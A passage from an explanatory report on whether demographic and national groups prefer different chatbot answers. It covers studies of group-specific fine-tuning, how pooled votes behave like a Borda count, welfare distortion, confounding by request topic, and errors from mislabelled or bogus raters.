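Ali and colleagues report that men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, measured as a difference in odds. If 30% of women called an answer toxic, about 26% of men would. Conservatives were more likely than liberals to consider the answers emotionally aware, and Black participants were more likely to do so than white participants.

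The researchers then fine-tuned seven small language models separately on feedback from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. Both groups in each comparison contributed the same number of ratings. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the fine-tuned models' answers. The researchers also varied three technical choices. The table gives the results in percentage points.

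| What the researchers compared | Quality scored | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback from women or men | Toxicity | 3.4 |
| Feedback from white or Black participants | Emotional awareness | 4.7 |
| Feedback from liberals or conservatives | Emotional awareness | 5.0 |
| Five-point ratings or yes-or-no ratings | Toxicity | 4.4 |
| Keeping every rating or taking a majority vote | Toxicity | 8.4 |
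| Two training methods, DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 13.9 |

DPO is direct preference optimisation. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores several attempts at the same request against one another.

Ali and colleagues conclude that the technical choices had stronger effects than the choice of raters. That holds for the training method and the handling of disagreement, but changing the rating scale made about as much difference as changing the group of raters. The comparison also depends on which options the researchers tried. An extreme way of handling disagreement, keeping only answers on which all raters agreed, removed nearly all the benefit of training. Raters disagreed on about 85% of the answers, so this rule discarded most of the data.

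Keeping every rating may have worked better than majority voting partly because it left more data to train on. But averaging the ratings for each answer worked almost as well as keeping them all, so the amount of data does not fully explain the difference.

The differences between groups may not reflect different preferences. Conservatives gave the original answers higher marks for emotional awareness, so their feedback gave less reason to change the model. But they may simply have rated more generously while wanting the same kind of answer as liberals. GPT-4o-mini also judged every model by the same standard, and Ali and colleagues did not ask conservatives whether they preferred the model trained on conservative feedback. The study therefore shows that a group's ratings can change a model, but not that the change suits the group better.

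### Do people in different countries want different answers?

Companies often adapt products to each country, and the voters on an English-language arena may differ from users elsewhere. But direct comparisons between countries show fairly small differences. On marketing ideas, *Creativity Benchmark* (2025) found that Australian and British participants tended to prefer DeepSeek Chat, while Americans preferred OpenAI's o3. The gap between the best and worst models was usually below 0.3 on the Bradley-Terry scale, which means the best would beat the worst at most about 57% of the time. In the study by Ali and colleagues, Germans and Americans did not differ significantly in how toxic or helpful they found the answers.

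These countries have much in common, but *PLURAL* (2026) covers a wider range. Participants in India, Brazil and Japan compared an ordinary language model with a version trained on a global dataset of values, without knowing which was which. The probability of preferring the trained version was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result was not statistically significant. Some participants described its answers as distinctly Indian or Japanese, but people may also have liked it for reasons unrelated to their country. Asking people in each country to judge answers written for another would help separate these explanations.

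The largest study found wide variation within every country. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as one for travel recommendations, and chose one of four answers to each. The researchers had written or selected three of the answers to reflect different values. For someone grieving, for example, one answer might appeal to religious faith and another give secular advice.

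Most of the analysis concerned two contrasts that sociologists use to compare societies. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and the other from physical and economic security to individual self-expression. In each country, people's average choices clustered around the middle but spread in all directions. Some of that spread is due to chance, because each person's score is based on only a handful of choices per contrast.

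The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. When answering in English, the models almost always leaned towards secular and self-expressive values, a range that covered only 41% of the participants. The models may satisfy more people than this figure suggests, because a person who cared only about clear writing would also tend to score near the middle and could fall outside the models' range.

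The models' similarity also limits what votes can show. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four answers from the same model expressed traditional values, or none emphasised security. If both answers to a grieving person are secular, votes can't show whether religious and non-religious users disagree about faith. The small group differences in HUMAINE and SEAL Showdown could therefore partly reflect how similar the answers were. They are good evidence about current models, but they could underestimate how much people's choices would differ if the answers were more varied.

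### What happens when votes from different groups are pooled?

Combining people's votes into one score involves choosing how to settle their disagreements. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that fitting a Bradley-Terry model to votes from people with different preferences ranks answers as a *Borda count* would, by how often each answer beats the others on average.

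The reason lies in how the fitting works. The program adjusts the scores until, for every answer A,

average predicted win rate of A = average actual win rate of A

where both averages cover all of A's opponents. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores have to follow the same order as the actual averages. The proof assumes unlimited votes, with every pair of answers compared equally often.

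Suppose a chatbot can give a detailed, medium or short answer. Sixty per cent of users prefer the detailed answer, then the medium one, then the short one. The other 40% prefer the medium answer, then the short one, then the detailed one. Everyone votes according to their own preferences.

| Answer | Beats detailed | Beats medium | Beats short | Average win rate | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
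| Detailed | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Short | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | -1.24 |

The medium answer gets the highest score, although 60% of users prefer the detailed one. The formula predicts from these scores that the medium answer would beat the detailed one 58% of the time, but it wins only 40%. More votes would not correct this, because a single set of scores cannot represent two groups that rank the answers differently.

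The medium answer is a sensible compromise here, since nobody likes it least. But Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that Borda counts have long been criticised because they can favour bland options over ones that some people love and others dislike. A chatbot trained this way could become acceptable to most people without being many people's favourite.

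The result also depends on which other answers are included. Without the short answer, the detailed answer would win by 60% to 40%, even with everyone's preferences unchanged. This matters because language models often produce near-copies of the same answer, and adding them can change the scores of the other answers.

Voters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% who like detailed answers pretended to prefer short answers to medium ones, the medium answer's average would fall to 40% and the detailed answer would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people giving feedback have an incentive to misreport their preferences in this way.

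Developers sometimes take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the scores. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces a different rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. The detailed answer would then come first, so this step in preparing the data can decide which group gets its favourite.

### Votes don't show how much people care

Siththaranjan and colleagues also describe a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of US aid for low-income students. If developers train the chatbot on their votes, it will mention the grants less often. This benefits most users slightly, but a minority lose information that could determine whether they can afford college.

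Suppose 80% of users are 1 point better off without the information and 20% are 10 points worse off. Removing it wins 80% of the votes but lowers average welfare by 1.2 points. Collecting more votes would not reveal the loss because, as Aiyer and Shao explain, single votes don't show how strongly people feel. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving extra weight to strong preferences can give control to a small group with extreme views.

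Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much welfare a training method can lose in the worst case. *Distortion* is the best achievable average welfare divided by the average welfare that the method achieves, so 1 is perfect. A method called Nash learning has the lowest possible worst-case distortion. It looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat on average in a vote. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, give its limit as

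β/2 × (exp(β) + 1)/(exp(β) - 1)

where β measures how reliably people vote for the answer that suits them better, and welfare runs from 0 to 1. With β at 1, people choose their ideal answer over a worthless one 73% of the time, and the limit is 1.08. With β at 5, they do so more than 99% of the time, and the limit rises to 2.5. More reliable voters make the worst case worse because a slight preference and a strong one then produce nearly the same vote.

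When β is large, the standard training methods can do about twice as badly as Nash learning, or worse. But in the example above, Nash learning would choose the detailed answer, which 40% of users like least. It gives a better guarantee about the average but doesn't protect every group.

### Protecting groups, separating them or letting users choose

One response is to choose the model that gives the worst-served group the best result. In the Pell Grant example, this would keep the information. But developers would need to know which group is worst served, and they may not be able to work that out from a single vote per person. As Halpern and colleagues explain, if half of all users choose answer A and half choose B, everyone might be nearly indifferent, or two camps might each strongly dislike what the other wants. Profile attributes can help if the camps match recorded groups, but they don't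 show how strongly people feel. Collecting at least two votes from each person can supply the missing information under some conditions.

Protecting the worst-off group also gives a lot of power to whoever defines the groups. A small group with unusual tastes could determine the choice of model for everybody, and with so few votes, its apparent tastes might be due to chance.

Giving each group its own model avoids this conflict. Brodkey and colleagues illustrate the possible gain with two equally large groups that want opposite answers. If everyone has to get the same answer, or the same random mix of the two, average welfare cannot exceed 0.5. If the developer knows each user's group, average welfare can reach 1.

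But people belong to several groups at once. Someone can be over 55, a lawyer and a Democrat, and those three groups may want different answers. Ten overlapping groups could require 1,024 separate models, one for each combination, and each model would have very few votes to learn from. Brodkey and colleagues instead propose keeping a preferred mixture of answers for each group and combining the mixtures for each user. They tested this on people's ratings of four coffees. With Nash learning on pooled votes, the worst-served group could have done 28% better with its own best mixture. Their method reduced that gap to 8%.

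Tastes in coffee are much simpler than tastes in conversation. No method of this kind can help much when a group's members disagree. Ali and colleagues found that agreement about toxicity within their groups ranged from only 0.33 to 0.44, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues found wide variation within each country. A model for women or for Brazilians would suit the average member, but many members would still get answers they didn't want.

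Users could instead tell the chatbot what they want, which needs no profile and doesn't assume that people resemble their group. This should work well for simple requests, such as shorter answers, but values may be harder to adjust. Zhang and colleagues tried to steer models towards particular values by showing them ten examples of preferred answers, and also by further training. Neither method worked when the examples came from PRISM, because the answers people had chosen between were too similar. Both worked better when the researchers had a model write four answers reflecting different values and used those instead. The models given further training then beat the originals about 70% to 90% of the time, as judged by another language model.

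Steering also depends on users knowing what to ask for. A student who has never heard of Pell Grants can't tell a chatbot to mention them.

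## Do groups differ in taste, or in what they ask?

Groups with the same taste can vote differently on the same models because they ask different questions. Suppose that in every group, model A wins 60% of the votes against model B on coding requests and 40% on other requests. If software engineers ask about code 80% of the time and other users do so 20% of the time, A wins 56% of the engineers' votes overall and 44% of the other users' votes.

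| Who is voting | Share of requests about code | A wins on code | A wins on other requests | A wins overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 60% | 40% | 56% |
| Other users | 20% | 60% | 40% | 44% |

Engineers would choose A's answer 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56% of the time. Separate rankings would put A first among engineers and B first among everyone else. Yet an engineer and a teacher who judged answers to the same request would be equally likely to choose A's answer.

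The false gap equals the difference in how often the groups raise a topic, multiplied by the difference in A's win rate between topics. Here that is 0.6 × 20 points, or 12 points. PRISM found only modest differences in what groups ask about, but with the same 20-point difference in win rate, a 10-point difference in how often groups raise a topic would produce a false gap of 2 points, as large as the typical profession effect on SEAL Showdown.

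Topic is a confounder in this example because it differs between the groups and affects the votes. It can also hide a real difference. Suppose engineers like A less than other users do on both kinds of request, choosing it 55% of the time for code and 30% of the time for other requests. A would still win 50% of the engineers' votes and 44% of other users' votes, so engineers would appear to like A more.

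*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that a user's goals can shape both the requests they write and the answers they choose. Someone who enjoys an argument might ask about controversial subjects and also prefer blunt answers. The paper's experiment varies the strength of this link, measured by ρ, the share of requests whose type matches the user's goal. With two types of request, a ρ of 0.5 means the type is unrelated to the goal, so there is no confounding. If ρ were 1, each kind of user would write only one kind of request, and no analysis of the votes could separate the users' tastes from the effect of the requests.

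### Comparing votes on similar requests

The obvious remedy is to compare groups within each topic, or to add topic terms to the Bradley-Terry model. In the engineers example, this removes the gap completely. On SEAL Showdown, it removed nearly half of the profession effect.

This works only as well as the topic labels. Suppose a program labels 90% of requests correctly. Then 97% of the engineers' requests labelled as coding would really be about code, compared with 69% of other users', because other users write so many non-coding requests that could be mislabelled. A would win 59% of the engineers' "coding" votes and 54% of the other users', so about half of the original 12-point gap would remain.

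Even accurate topic labels can be too broad. "Coding" covers both a student's first program and a fault in a bank's payment system. Suppose model A wins 70% of the votes on hard coding requests and 45% on easy ones, regardless of who votes. If 80% of engineers' coding requests are hard and 30% of other users' are, model A wins 65% of the engineers' coding votes and 52.5% of the others'. Controlling for topic would not remove any of this gap, and an analyst might mistake it for a difference in taste.

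Narrower labels help, but they leave fewer votes under each label. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorts LMArena's requests into 400 clusters, a compromise between describing requests precisely and having enough data in each cluster. With that many clusters, a HUMAINE group would have only about 5 to 7 comparisons in each, spread across all the models.

Reweighting gives each group the same mix of requests. Suppose 80% of engineers' votes are about code. To make code half of each group's total, an analyst would count each engineer's coding vote as 0.625 of a vote and each of their other votes as 2.5. This makes the estimate less precise because it gives a small share of the votes large weights. A thousand engineers' votes would carry about as much information as 640 unweighted ones, or 190 if engineers asked about code 95% of the time. The choice of mix also affects the result if the groups'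 tastes differ on one topic and agree on another.

Matching instead pairs each engineer's request with a similar one from a non-engineer and drops requests that have no match. It tends to drop the most specialised requests, because non-engineers don't write similar ones. Engineers' preferences may be most unusual on those requests.

Style control adjusts for how answers look, so it does little to correct for differences in what groups ask. It can also hide the tastes the analyst wants to study. If older people prefer shorter answers, that is a real preference, and it may be why they favour a particular model. The analyst can fit a separate length term for each age group and report those terms as a finding.

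Controlling for topic can have a similar drawback. If lawyers favour a model because it drafts contracts well, a law firm would want to know that, but the adjustment removes this preference from the results. People's tastes may also affect what they ask. Someone who finds chatbots cold may stop asking them for personal advice, so controlling for topic would remove part of the effect of that person's taste.

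### Safety ratings of the same conversations

Researchers can avoid differences in what people ask by giving everyone the same answers to judge. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues at Google (2023) did this for safety ratings in *DICES Dataset*, using conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. They recruited 123 people in the US, aiming for equal numbers in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. Each person rated all 350 conversations, so no group could have received milder ones than another. After removing 19 people for poor-quality work, the researchers had 104 ratings for every conversation.

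Homan and colleagues combined these ratings with a second DICES set, in which people in India and the US rated 990 conversations. Besides the interaction between race and gender described earlier, they found that education was mostly unrelated to the ratings and that age had a strong effect. Moving from one generation to the next changed the odds of a "safe" rating by about 35%, enough to lower the share of safe ratings from 60% to 49%. However, the paper is inconsistent about the direction of this effect. According to the text of the results, older people gave fewer safe ratings, but according to a figure caption and the discussion, younger people rated more conversations unsafe.

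Combining the sets also brought back some of the confounding. The set of 350 conversations had a larger share of unsafe ones, and all its raters lived in the US. Ratings differed more between batches than between any demographic groups. Homan and colleagues included the batch in their analysis, but a group's apparent sensitivity could still depend on which conversations its members saw.

Findings from related tasks differ on how much demographics matter. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) found that demographics only weakly predicted ratings in the DICES dataset. Demographics predicted some other judgements better, and both age and occupation helped predict how offensive people found comments in the POPQUORN dataset.

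In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) analysed the same offensiveness ratings and found no overall effect of any demographic attribute. Their statistical model allowed for each person's general tendency to give high or low ratings, so a few unusually strict people could not make their whole age group look strict. They did find that hateful words affected older people's ratings more, so groups can differ on particular texts even when their average ratings are alike. But the method is designed to shrink small effects towards zero, so it could have missed modest differences in the averages.

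Like the labels for contentious text discussed earlier, all these ratings are only limited evidence about votes.

### "Your Mileage May Vary"

*Your Mileage May Vary* (Wang, Cercas Curry and Plaza-del-Arco, 2025) studied which answers people prefer to personal dilemmas, such as how to respond when a relative asks for money and you are short yourself. It reanalysed data from *Language Model Council* (2024), in which 20 models wrote the dilemmas in full and answered them. People recruited through Prolific then compared answers from nine of the models, making 1,343 judgements. An average of 11 people judged each answer. Participants also gave their age, gender, country, education and use of AI, and completed an empathy questionnaire.

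Participants as a whole ranked Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus first. The rank of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-110B differed by as many as seven places, out of a possible eight, between British and American participants. But only 26 participants were American, compared with 181 from the UK. If the Americans made a proportionate share of the judgements, they made about 170, or roughly 20 for each model. The standard error of each model's win rate among Americans would then be about 11 percentage points, so a difference of several places could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues did not test the group rankings for statistical significance.

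They suggest that empathy helps to explain the difference between countries, because more empathic groups ranked Qwen1.5-110B lower. They describe the British participants as more empathic, but in their own table Americans scored 3.11 out of 5 for understanding other people's feelings and the British scored 2.89. On those scores, the Americans were more empathic and ranked Qwen1.5-110B higher, so empathy cannot explain the gap in the way they propose.

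The comparison by empathy is more reliable because Wang and colleagues divided participants into two halves. Meta's Llama 3 70B ranked in the top two among the more empathic half but fifth overall, while Qwen1.5-110B ranked in the top two among the less empathic half. Participants described Llama's answers as emotionally intelligent 82% of the time, compared with 58% for Qwen's. One Llama answer acknowledged the person's feelings for nearly half its length before giving advice, while Qwen's example moved quickly to practical suggestions. Different preferences for these styles could plausibly explain the rankings. But each half made only about 80 judgements per model, which gives a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

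Two people who compared the same answers agreed only 51.9% of the time. If this is a simple percentage, random choices would produce 50% agreement, and the typical comparison must have split people about 60 to 40. People may have had very individual tastes or found the answers hard to tell apart. Either way, a person's group could explain only a small part of their choices.

### Community Alignment

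Zhang and colleagues gave fixed answers to far more people. Each request in their five-country survey came with the three answers chosen for their values and a default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows how often people chose the default.

| Country | Chose the default answer |
|---|---|
| US | 61% |
| Italy | 53% |
| France | 51% |
| Brazil | 45% |
| India | 35% |

The gap between the US and India is 26 points, and differences in what people ask cannot account for it. Americans may have a stronger preference for an answer that takes no particular perspective. The default may also have read better in the original English than in translation, although half of the Indian participants read it in English too. Careless voting could have contributed, because someone choosing among four answers at random would pick the default 25% of the time. But if Indians otherwise had the same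 tastes as Americans, about 72% of them would have had to choose at random to bring the default's share down to 35%, which is hard to believe.

Zhang and colleagues found little difference in values between countries. They suggest that everyday requests rarely bring out national differences in values. However, their main comparison leaves out every choice of the default, so it uses 39% of Americans' choices and 65% of Indians'. This makes the similarity between countries harder to interpret.

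The researchers then collected the Community Alignment dataset, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Some conversations began with a request from a shared list, and participants wrote all the later messages themselves. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 shared requests. An analyst could compare how age groups judged these identical answers, then check whether the same differences appear when people write their own requests. Participants explained 44% of their choices in writing, so an analyst could also check whether two groups chose the same answer for different reasons.

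Asking everyone to judge the same fixed answers makes a study less realistic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people may judge answers differently when the request is their own. Someone might enjoy a clever answer about a stranger's family quarrel but want a kinder one about their own. Researchers could keep some realism by collecting requests from both engineers and teachers, then asking both groups to judge the answers to all of them. This would separate the effect of who asked from the effect of who judged.

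### Familiarity, language and overlapping attributes

Familiarity with chatbots may account for part of HUMAINE's age effect. Regular users may vote for the style they are used to, and they may also write clearer requests and so get better answers. Showing everyone the same answers removes only the effect of differences in requests.

Experience with technology also affects who completes a study. Participants aged 55 and over had so much trouble with the Community Alignment software that the researchers had to help them by video call, and many finished late or not at all. The older people who finished were probably more comfortable with computers than others their age, so the dataset could understate age differences.

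Voters who write in different languages can also get different answers from the same model. Zhang and colleagues found that some models expressed more traditional values in Hindi than in English. When they asked a small Llama model to introduce a paper about Wikipedia, the English version emphasised inclusivity and civic engagement, while the Hindi version emphasised free access and saving time. If Hindi speakers on a voting site favour a different model from English speakers, they may be judging different answers rather than differing in taste.

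Participants from different countries often differ in age too. In Community Alignment, 74% of the Indian participants were under 35, compared with 42% of the Americans. Community Alignment also includes balanced samples, but each is matched to AI users in its own country, and the shares under 35 are still 67% and 40%. These samples can show how typical users in the two countries differ, but not whether Indians and Americans of the same age differ.

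Age, education and profession overlap in the same way. Suppose people under 40 choose A 60% of the time and older people 45%, whatever their job. If 70% of engineers and 40% of lawyers are under 40, engineers will choose A 55.5% of the time and lawyers 51%, a 4.5-point difference that comes entirely from age.

Including both age and profession in the analysis can separate their effects, provided there are enough older engineers and younger lawyers. Some combinations hardly exist, such as 20-year-olds with doctorates. An attribute can also stand in for a trait that few sign-up forms record. Women in Wang and colleagues' study scored higher than men on empathy, so a difference in which model men and women prefer could be partly due to empathy.

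### The same rating can mean different things

A tie can mean that the answers are equally good, that both are useless, or that the voter can't tell. An expert might call a tie after checking that both answers are correct, while a beginner might call one because neither makes sense to them. Counting each tie as half a win treats these as the same judgement.

Differences in how readily people pick a winner matter most when two answers are nearly alike. *Who Defines "Best"?* identifies many such pairs on LMArena, and users picked a winner in 79% of them.

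Safety ratings have a similar problem. DICES counted a conversation as unsafe for a given person if they answered "yes" to any of the 16 safety questions. Suppose one group answers "yes" to each question 2% of the time and another 3%. If the answers were independent, the first group would rate 28% of conversations unsafe and the second 39%. A one-point difference in willingness to say "yes" becomes an 11-point difference in the overall rating.

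The disagreement between experts and the crowd in DICES looks like a difference in standards. In 30% of the conversations, experts gave a rating of unsafe when most of the crowd chose safe, while the reverse happened in 4%. If both groups had the same standard and made random mistakes, the disagreements would probably have been less one-sided. The experts may have applied Google's rules more strictly, or noticed harms that the crowd missed.

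Researchers can check whether groups have different standards by showing them all the same few pairs of nearly identical answers, along with pairs where one answer is clearly worse. A group that reports more ties on the nearly identical pairs probably needs a larger difference before it chooses one answer. For ratings, survey researchers use *anchoring vignettes*, short examples that everyone rates, and compare each person's other ratings with their ratings of these examples.

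### When does the cause matter?

An analyst who claims that age causes a preference needs to specify what about age is responsible. It could be growing up without computers, more work experience or poorer eyesight, and each would call for a different comparison. Aroyo and colleagues treat demographic attributes as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. The analyst would also need to compare people who are alike in everything else that affects both age group and votes, and who use the ratings in the same way.

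Adding controls doesn't always help. Education affects which profession people enter, so controlling for profession would remove part of education's total effect. The control would still make sense in a study of whether education matters among people with the same job.

Because researchers can't randomly assign people an age, they could instead vary the answers people see. They could write a long and a short version of each answer with the same content, show each person one version at random alongside the same competing answer, and measure how much length changes the votes in each age group. This would not explain why length affects one group more than another. To study familiarity, they could give a chatbot to a random half of a group of non-users for a month, then ask everyone in the group to judge the same answers.

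A company choosing a chatbot for its engineers usually only needs to know which model engineers prefer for their work. In the opening example that is model A, which got 56% of engineers' votes, even though engineers have the same tastes as everyone else. The votes are a good guide as long as the company's engineers ask for the same kinds of things as the engineers who voted.

The reason matters more to a developer who wants to improve model A for other users. If the developer assumed the 44% meant that other users disliked A's tone, changing the tone could make A worse at code without fixing its weakness elsewhere. The reason also matters to a service that can use both models. Giving engineers A and everyone else B would give users the answer they prefer 56% of the time. Sending coding requests to A and all other requests to B would raise that to 60% in both groups, and the service wouldn't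 need to know anyone's profession.

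## Can the profiles and the samples be trusted?

A comparison between groups can be wrong because some voters' profiles are false or out of date. Even if every profile is accurate, the comparison can be wrong because the voters are unlike the people who will use the model. Collecting more votes on the same site does not fix either problem.

### Wrong answers on the profile form

Many people who do paid online tasks admit to giving false answers about themselves. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) surveyed workers on Mechanical Turk (MTurk), Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Of these workers, 52% said they answer untruthfully about their age, 42% about their gender and 32% about their education. About 80% said they would give a false answer to a question that they felt violated their privacy, and some worried that their education could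 count against them. Someone who lies on one form may tell the truth on most others, so the share of recorded ages that are wrong may be lower than 52%.

People who would rather not answer an optional question can leave it blank. *LaMDA* (2022) reports that 86% of the 106 volunteers who talked to an early chatbot Google was developing filled in an optional demographic survey. Requiring an answer will reduce the number of blanks, but it will probably lead more people to lie, which puts their votes in the wrong group instead of leaving them out of the comparison between groups.

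Correct profiles also go out of date. If a site records only an age band, about 30% of the people who ticked "25 to 34" will be 35 or older three years later. Asking for a year of birth avoids this. Jobs are harder to keep current because people tend to update their résumés when they are looking for work, so the copy on file may describe a job they have since left.

### What "Professional" means on SEAL Showdown

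Scale AI sorts Showdown's users into five education categories based on their résumés.

| Category | Share of users | Who belongs in it |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate | 21.3% | People who have finished or are enrolled in a doctoral or research programme, including medical degrees |
| Professional | 35.3% | People who have finished college and work in a professional field |
| College | 32.0% | People currently enrolled in college or university |
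| High school and below | 5.1% | People who finished high school or less |
| Other | 6.4% | Anyone else, such as people with vocational training |

The "Professional" category mixes education with employment. An accountant with a bachelor's degree and a lawyer with two degrees both belong in it, but no category fits the accountant if she loses her job. A first-year doctoral student counts as "Graduate". Comparing "College" with "Professional" would partly mean comparing students with workers, and therefore younger people with older ones.

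The categories may also make the users look more educated than they are. Scale AI reports that 88.6% have a college degree, but that includes the "College" group, which is defined as people who are still studying. Without that group, the figure is 56.6%. The true share is probably between the two, because only 23.2% of users are under 25, which suggests that some of the "College" group have graduated. Scale AI also describes the 56.6% as holding an advanced or professional degree, although a bachelor's degree and an office job are enough to be included.

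Sorting résumés also adds errors. Gu and colleagues had a language model assign each job title to a profession, but a title like "consultant" could mean a British hospital doctor or someone who advises companies. Scale AI gives no error rate for its education labels.

A similar task in a Pew Research Center study gives a rough idea of what to expect. In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o sorted written survey answers into categories and agreed with human coders on 89% of 1,200 answers. Pew had refined the model's instructions on those same answers, so the model may have done slightly worse on new ones.

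### How mislabelling shrinks a difference

Suppose engineers choose model A over model B 60% of the time and teachers do so 50% of the time. The two groups are the same size, and 20% of the people in each are mislabeled as belonging to the other.

| Label | Who is really in the group | How often it chooses A |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 80% engineers, 20% teachers | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58% |
| Teacher | 80% teachers, 20% engineers | 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% |

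The 10-point gap appears as 6 points. In general, if a share *e* of each group has the wrong label, the gap shrinks to (1 - 2*e*) times its true size. Mislabelling also makes real differences easier to miss, because detecting a 6-point gap takes about 2.8 times as many votes as detecting a 10-point gap.

Wrong labels distort results more for small groups. Suppose lawyers make up 5% of users, and the labels are right for 95% of lawyers and 95% of everyone else. Out of 1,000 users, 95 would be labeled lawyers, but only about half of them would be lawyers. A 10-point gap between lawyers and other users would then appear as about 5 points.

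Mislabelling probably isn't hiding a large average effect of profession on Showdown. If there were 12 equally large professions and 20% of labels were wrong at random, each profession's measured difference from the average would shrink by about 22%. The typical effect, estimated earlier at 2.1 points, would then truly be about 2.7 points. One small profession could still have a much larger effect.

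These calculations assume that errors are unrelated to votes. If people who lie about their age also vote carelessly, the errors can create a difference between groups instead of shrinking one.

### Who turns up to vote

An arena's voters select themselves, so they aren't a random sample. They have to hear about the site, sign up and agree to compare answers, and people who like trying new technology are more likely to do all three. On Showdown, the median age is 31, with 58.2% of users under 35 and 7.4% aged 55 or over. About a third of users live in Asia and a quarter in North America.

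The number of votes a person casts is weak evidence of how typical their tastes are. Scale AI argues that its voters are mostly casual users because about 60% have made three or fewer comparisons, but someone who uses a chatbot all day can still decline most of the comparisons it offers.

Chatbot users are also younger than the general population, so some of Showdown's skew is appropriate if the aim is to serve people who already use chatbots. In the Pew survey described earlier, American adults under 30 were about three times as likely to use ChatGPT as those aged 65 and over. The two groups are roughly the same size in the US, so there are about three younger users for every older one. Showdown has nearly eight users aged 18 to 34 for every user aged 55 or over. The age bands differ and most Showdown users live outside the US, but its voters seem young even for chatbot users. Its age bands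 also start at 18, although just over half of US teenagers have used chatbots for schoolwork, according to Pew Research Center's *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*.

Different chatbots also have users with different incomes. In March and April 2026, the research group Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos asked roughly 5,000 US adults which services they had used in the past week. Half of American adults live in households earning $100,000 or more. Among weekly users, the share was 60% for ChatGPT, 80% for Claude and 37% for Meta AI. A ranking that represents the preferences of Claude users well could therefore be a poor guide to what Meta AI users prefer.

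Weighting can correct an imbalance in an attribute only if the site has recorded that attribute. Neither Scale AI's published user mix nor HUMAINE's formula includes income, so neither shows whether richer and poorer people prefer different models.

Weighting by a recorded attribute can also fail. Suppose older people who use chatbots every day choose model A 60% of the time, and other older people choose it 40% of the time. Daily users make up 30% of older people in the population, but 90% of older people on the voting site. In the site's votes, older people would choose A 58% of the time, when the true figure is 46%. Post-stratification by age would give older voters more weight, but the estimate for their group would still be 58%.

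### What payment does

Payment attracts people who would not vote for fun, which can make a sample more varied. But when each vote earns a fixed amount, people can earn more per hour by reading less, and they can also earn more by opening several accounts. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling (2026) gives the hypothetical example of someone whose five AI-run accounts each complete 200 surveys a day at $1 per survey, earning $30,000 a month. In Pew's panel, which invites people by post from a random sample of US addresses, a cheat would earn about $22 a month. Yupp capped each account's monthly earnings, but the cap did not limit how many accounts someone could open.

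The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes online groups that share tips for getting into paid surveys, and Facebook posts offering MTurk worker IDs for sale. After such a sale, the account's profile may not describe the person answering the survey.

Mercer measured how common insincere answers are in an opt-in survey, which people can sign up for themselves. In November 2024, 11,114 people who said they were US adults answered questions that included four traps. 18% fell for at least one, including 10% who said they had visited the International Space Station and 6% who said they used Fizzypress, a social network that doesn't exist. Pew Research Center estimated in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in such surveys were bogus, but it used different methods, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much the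 problem has grown.

By contrast, Epoch AI surveyed people whom Ipsos had recruited through randomly chosen addresses. Fewer than 1% of them claimed to use "Clarity AI", which is also fictitious. That figure covers only one invented product, so it isn't directly comparable with the share who fell for any of four traps, but the share who fell for Fizzypress alone was still about seven times as large.

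Bogus respondents are more common in some groups than in others. The traps caught a disproportionate number of people who claimed to be under 30, and the share caught was 22 percentage points higher among those who said they were Hispanic than among non-Hispanic white respondents. Mercer attributes this to people falsely claiming to belong to those groups, perhaps because researchers particularly want respondents from them. People who claimed a college degree were also more likely to be caught than those who reported some college education.

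The same pattern on a voting site could produce a false group effect. Suppose everyone who reads the answers prefers model A 60% of the time, and bogus voters choose at random. If the share of bogus voters is 22 percentage points higher in one group than in another, A's win rate will be 2.2 points lower in that group. This difference is about the size of the profession effect on Showdown, and it would come entirely from people who hadn't read the answers and might not belong to the group.

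This kind of fraud has produced a false finding about young people. The polling company YouGov reported that 12% of people in England and Wales attended church at least monthly in 2024, up from 8% in 2018, and that attendance had risen among the young. It later found enough fraudulent respondents to change the result by a few points. The survey had quotas for young people of different ethnicities, and YouGov says fraudsters target such groups in the hope of getting more surveys and payments.

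NatCen, which runs the long-standing British Social Attitudes survey, found the opposite trend. Monthly attendance among Christians under 35 was 26%, down from an average of 36% in the three years before the pandemic.

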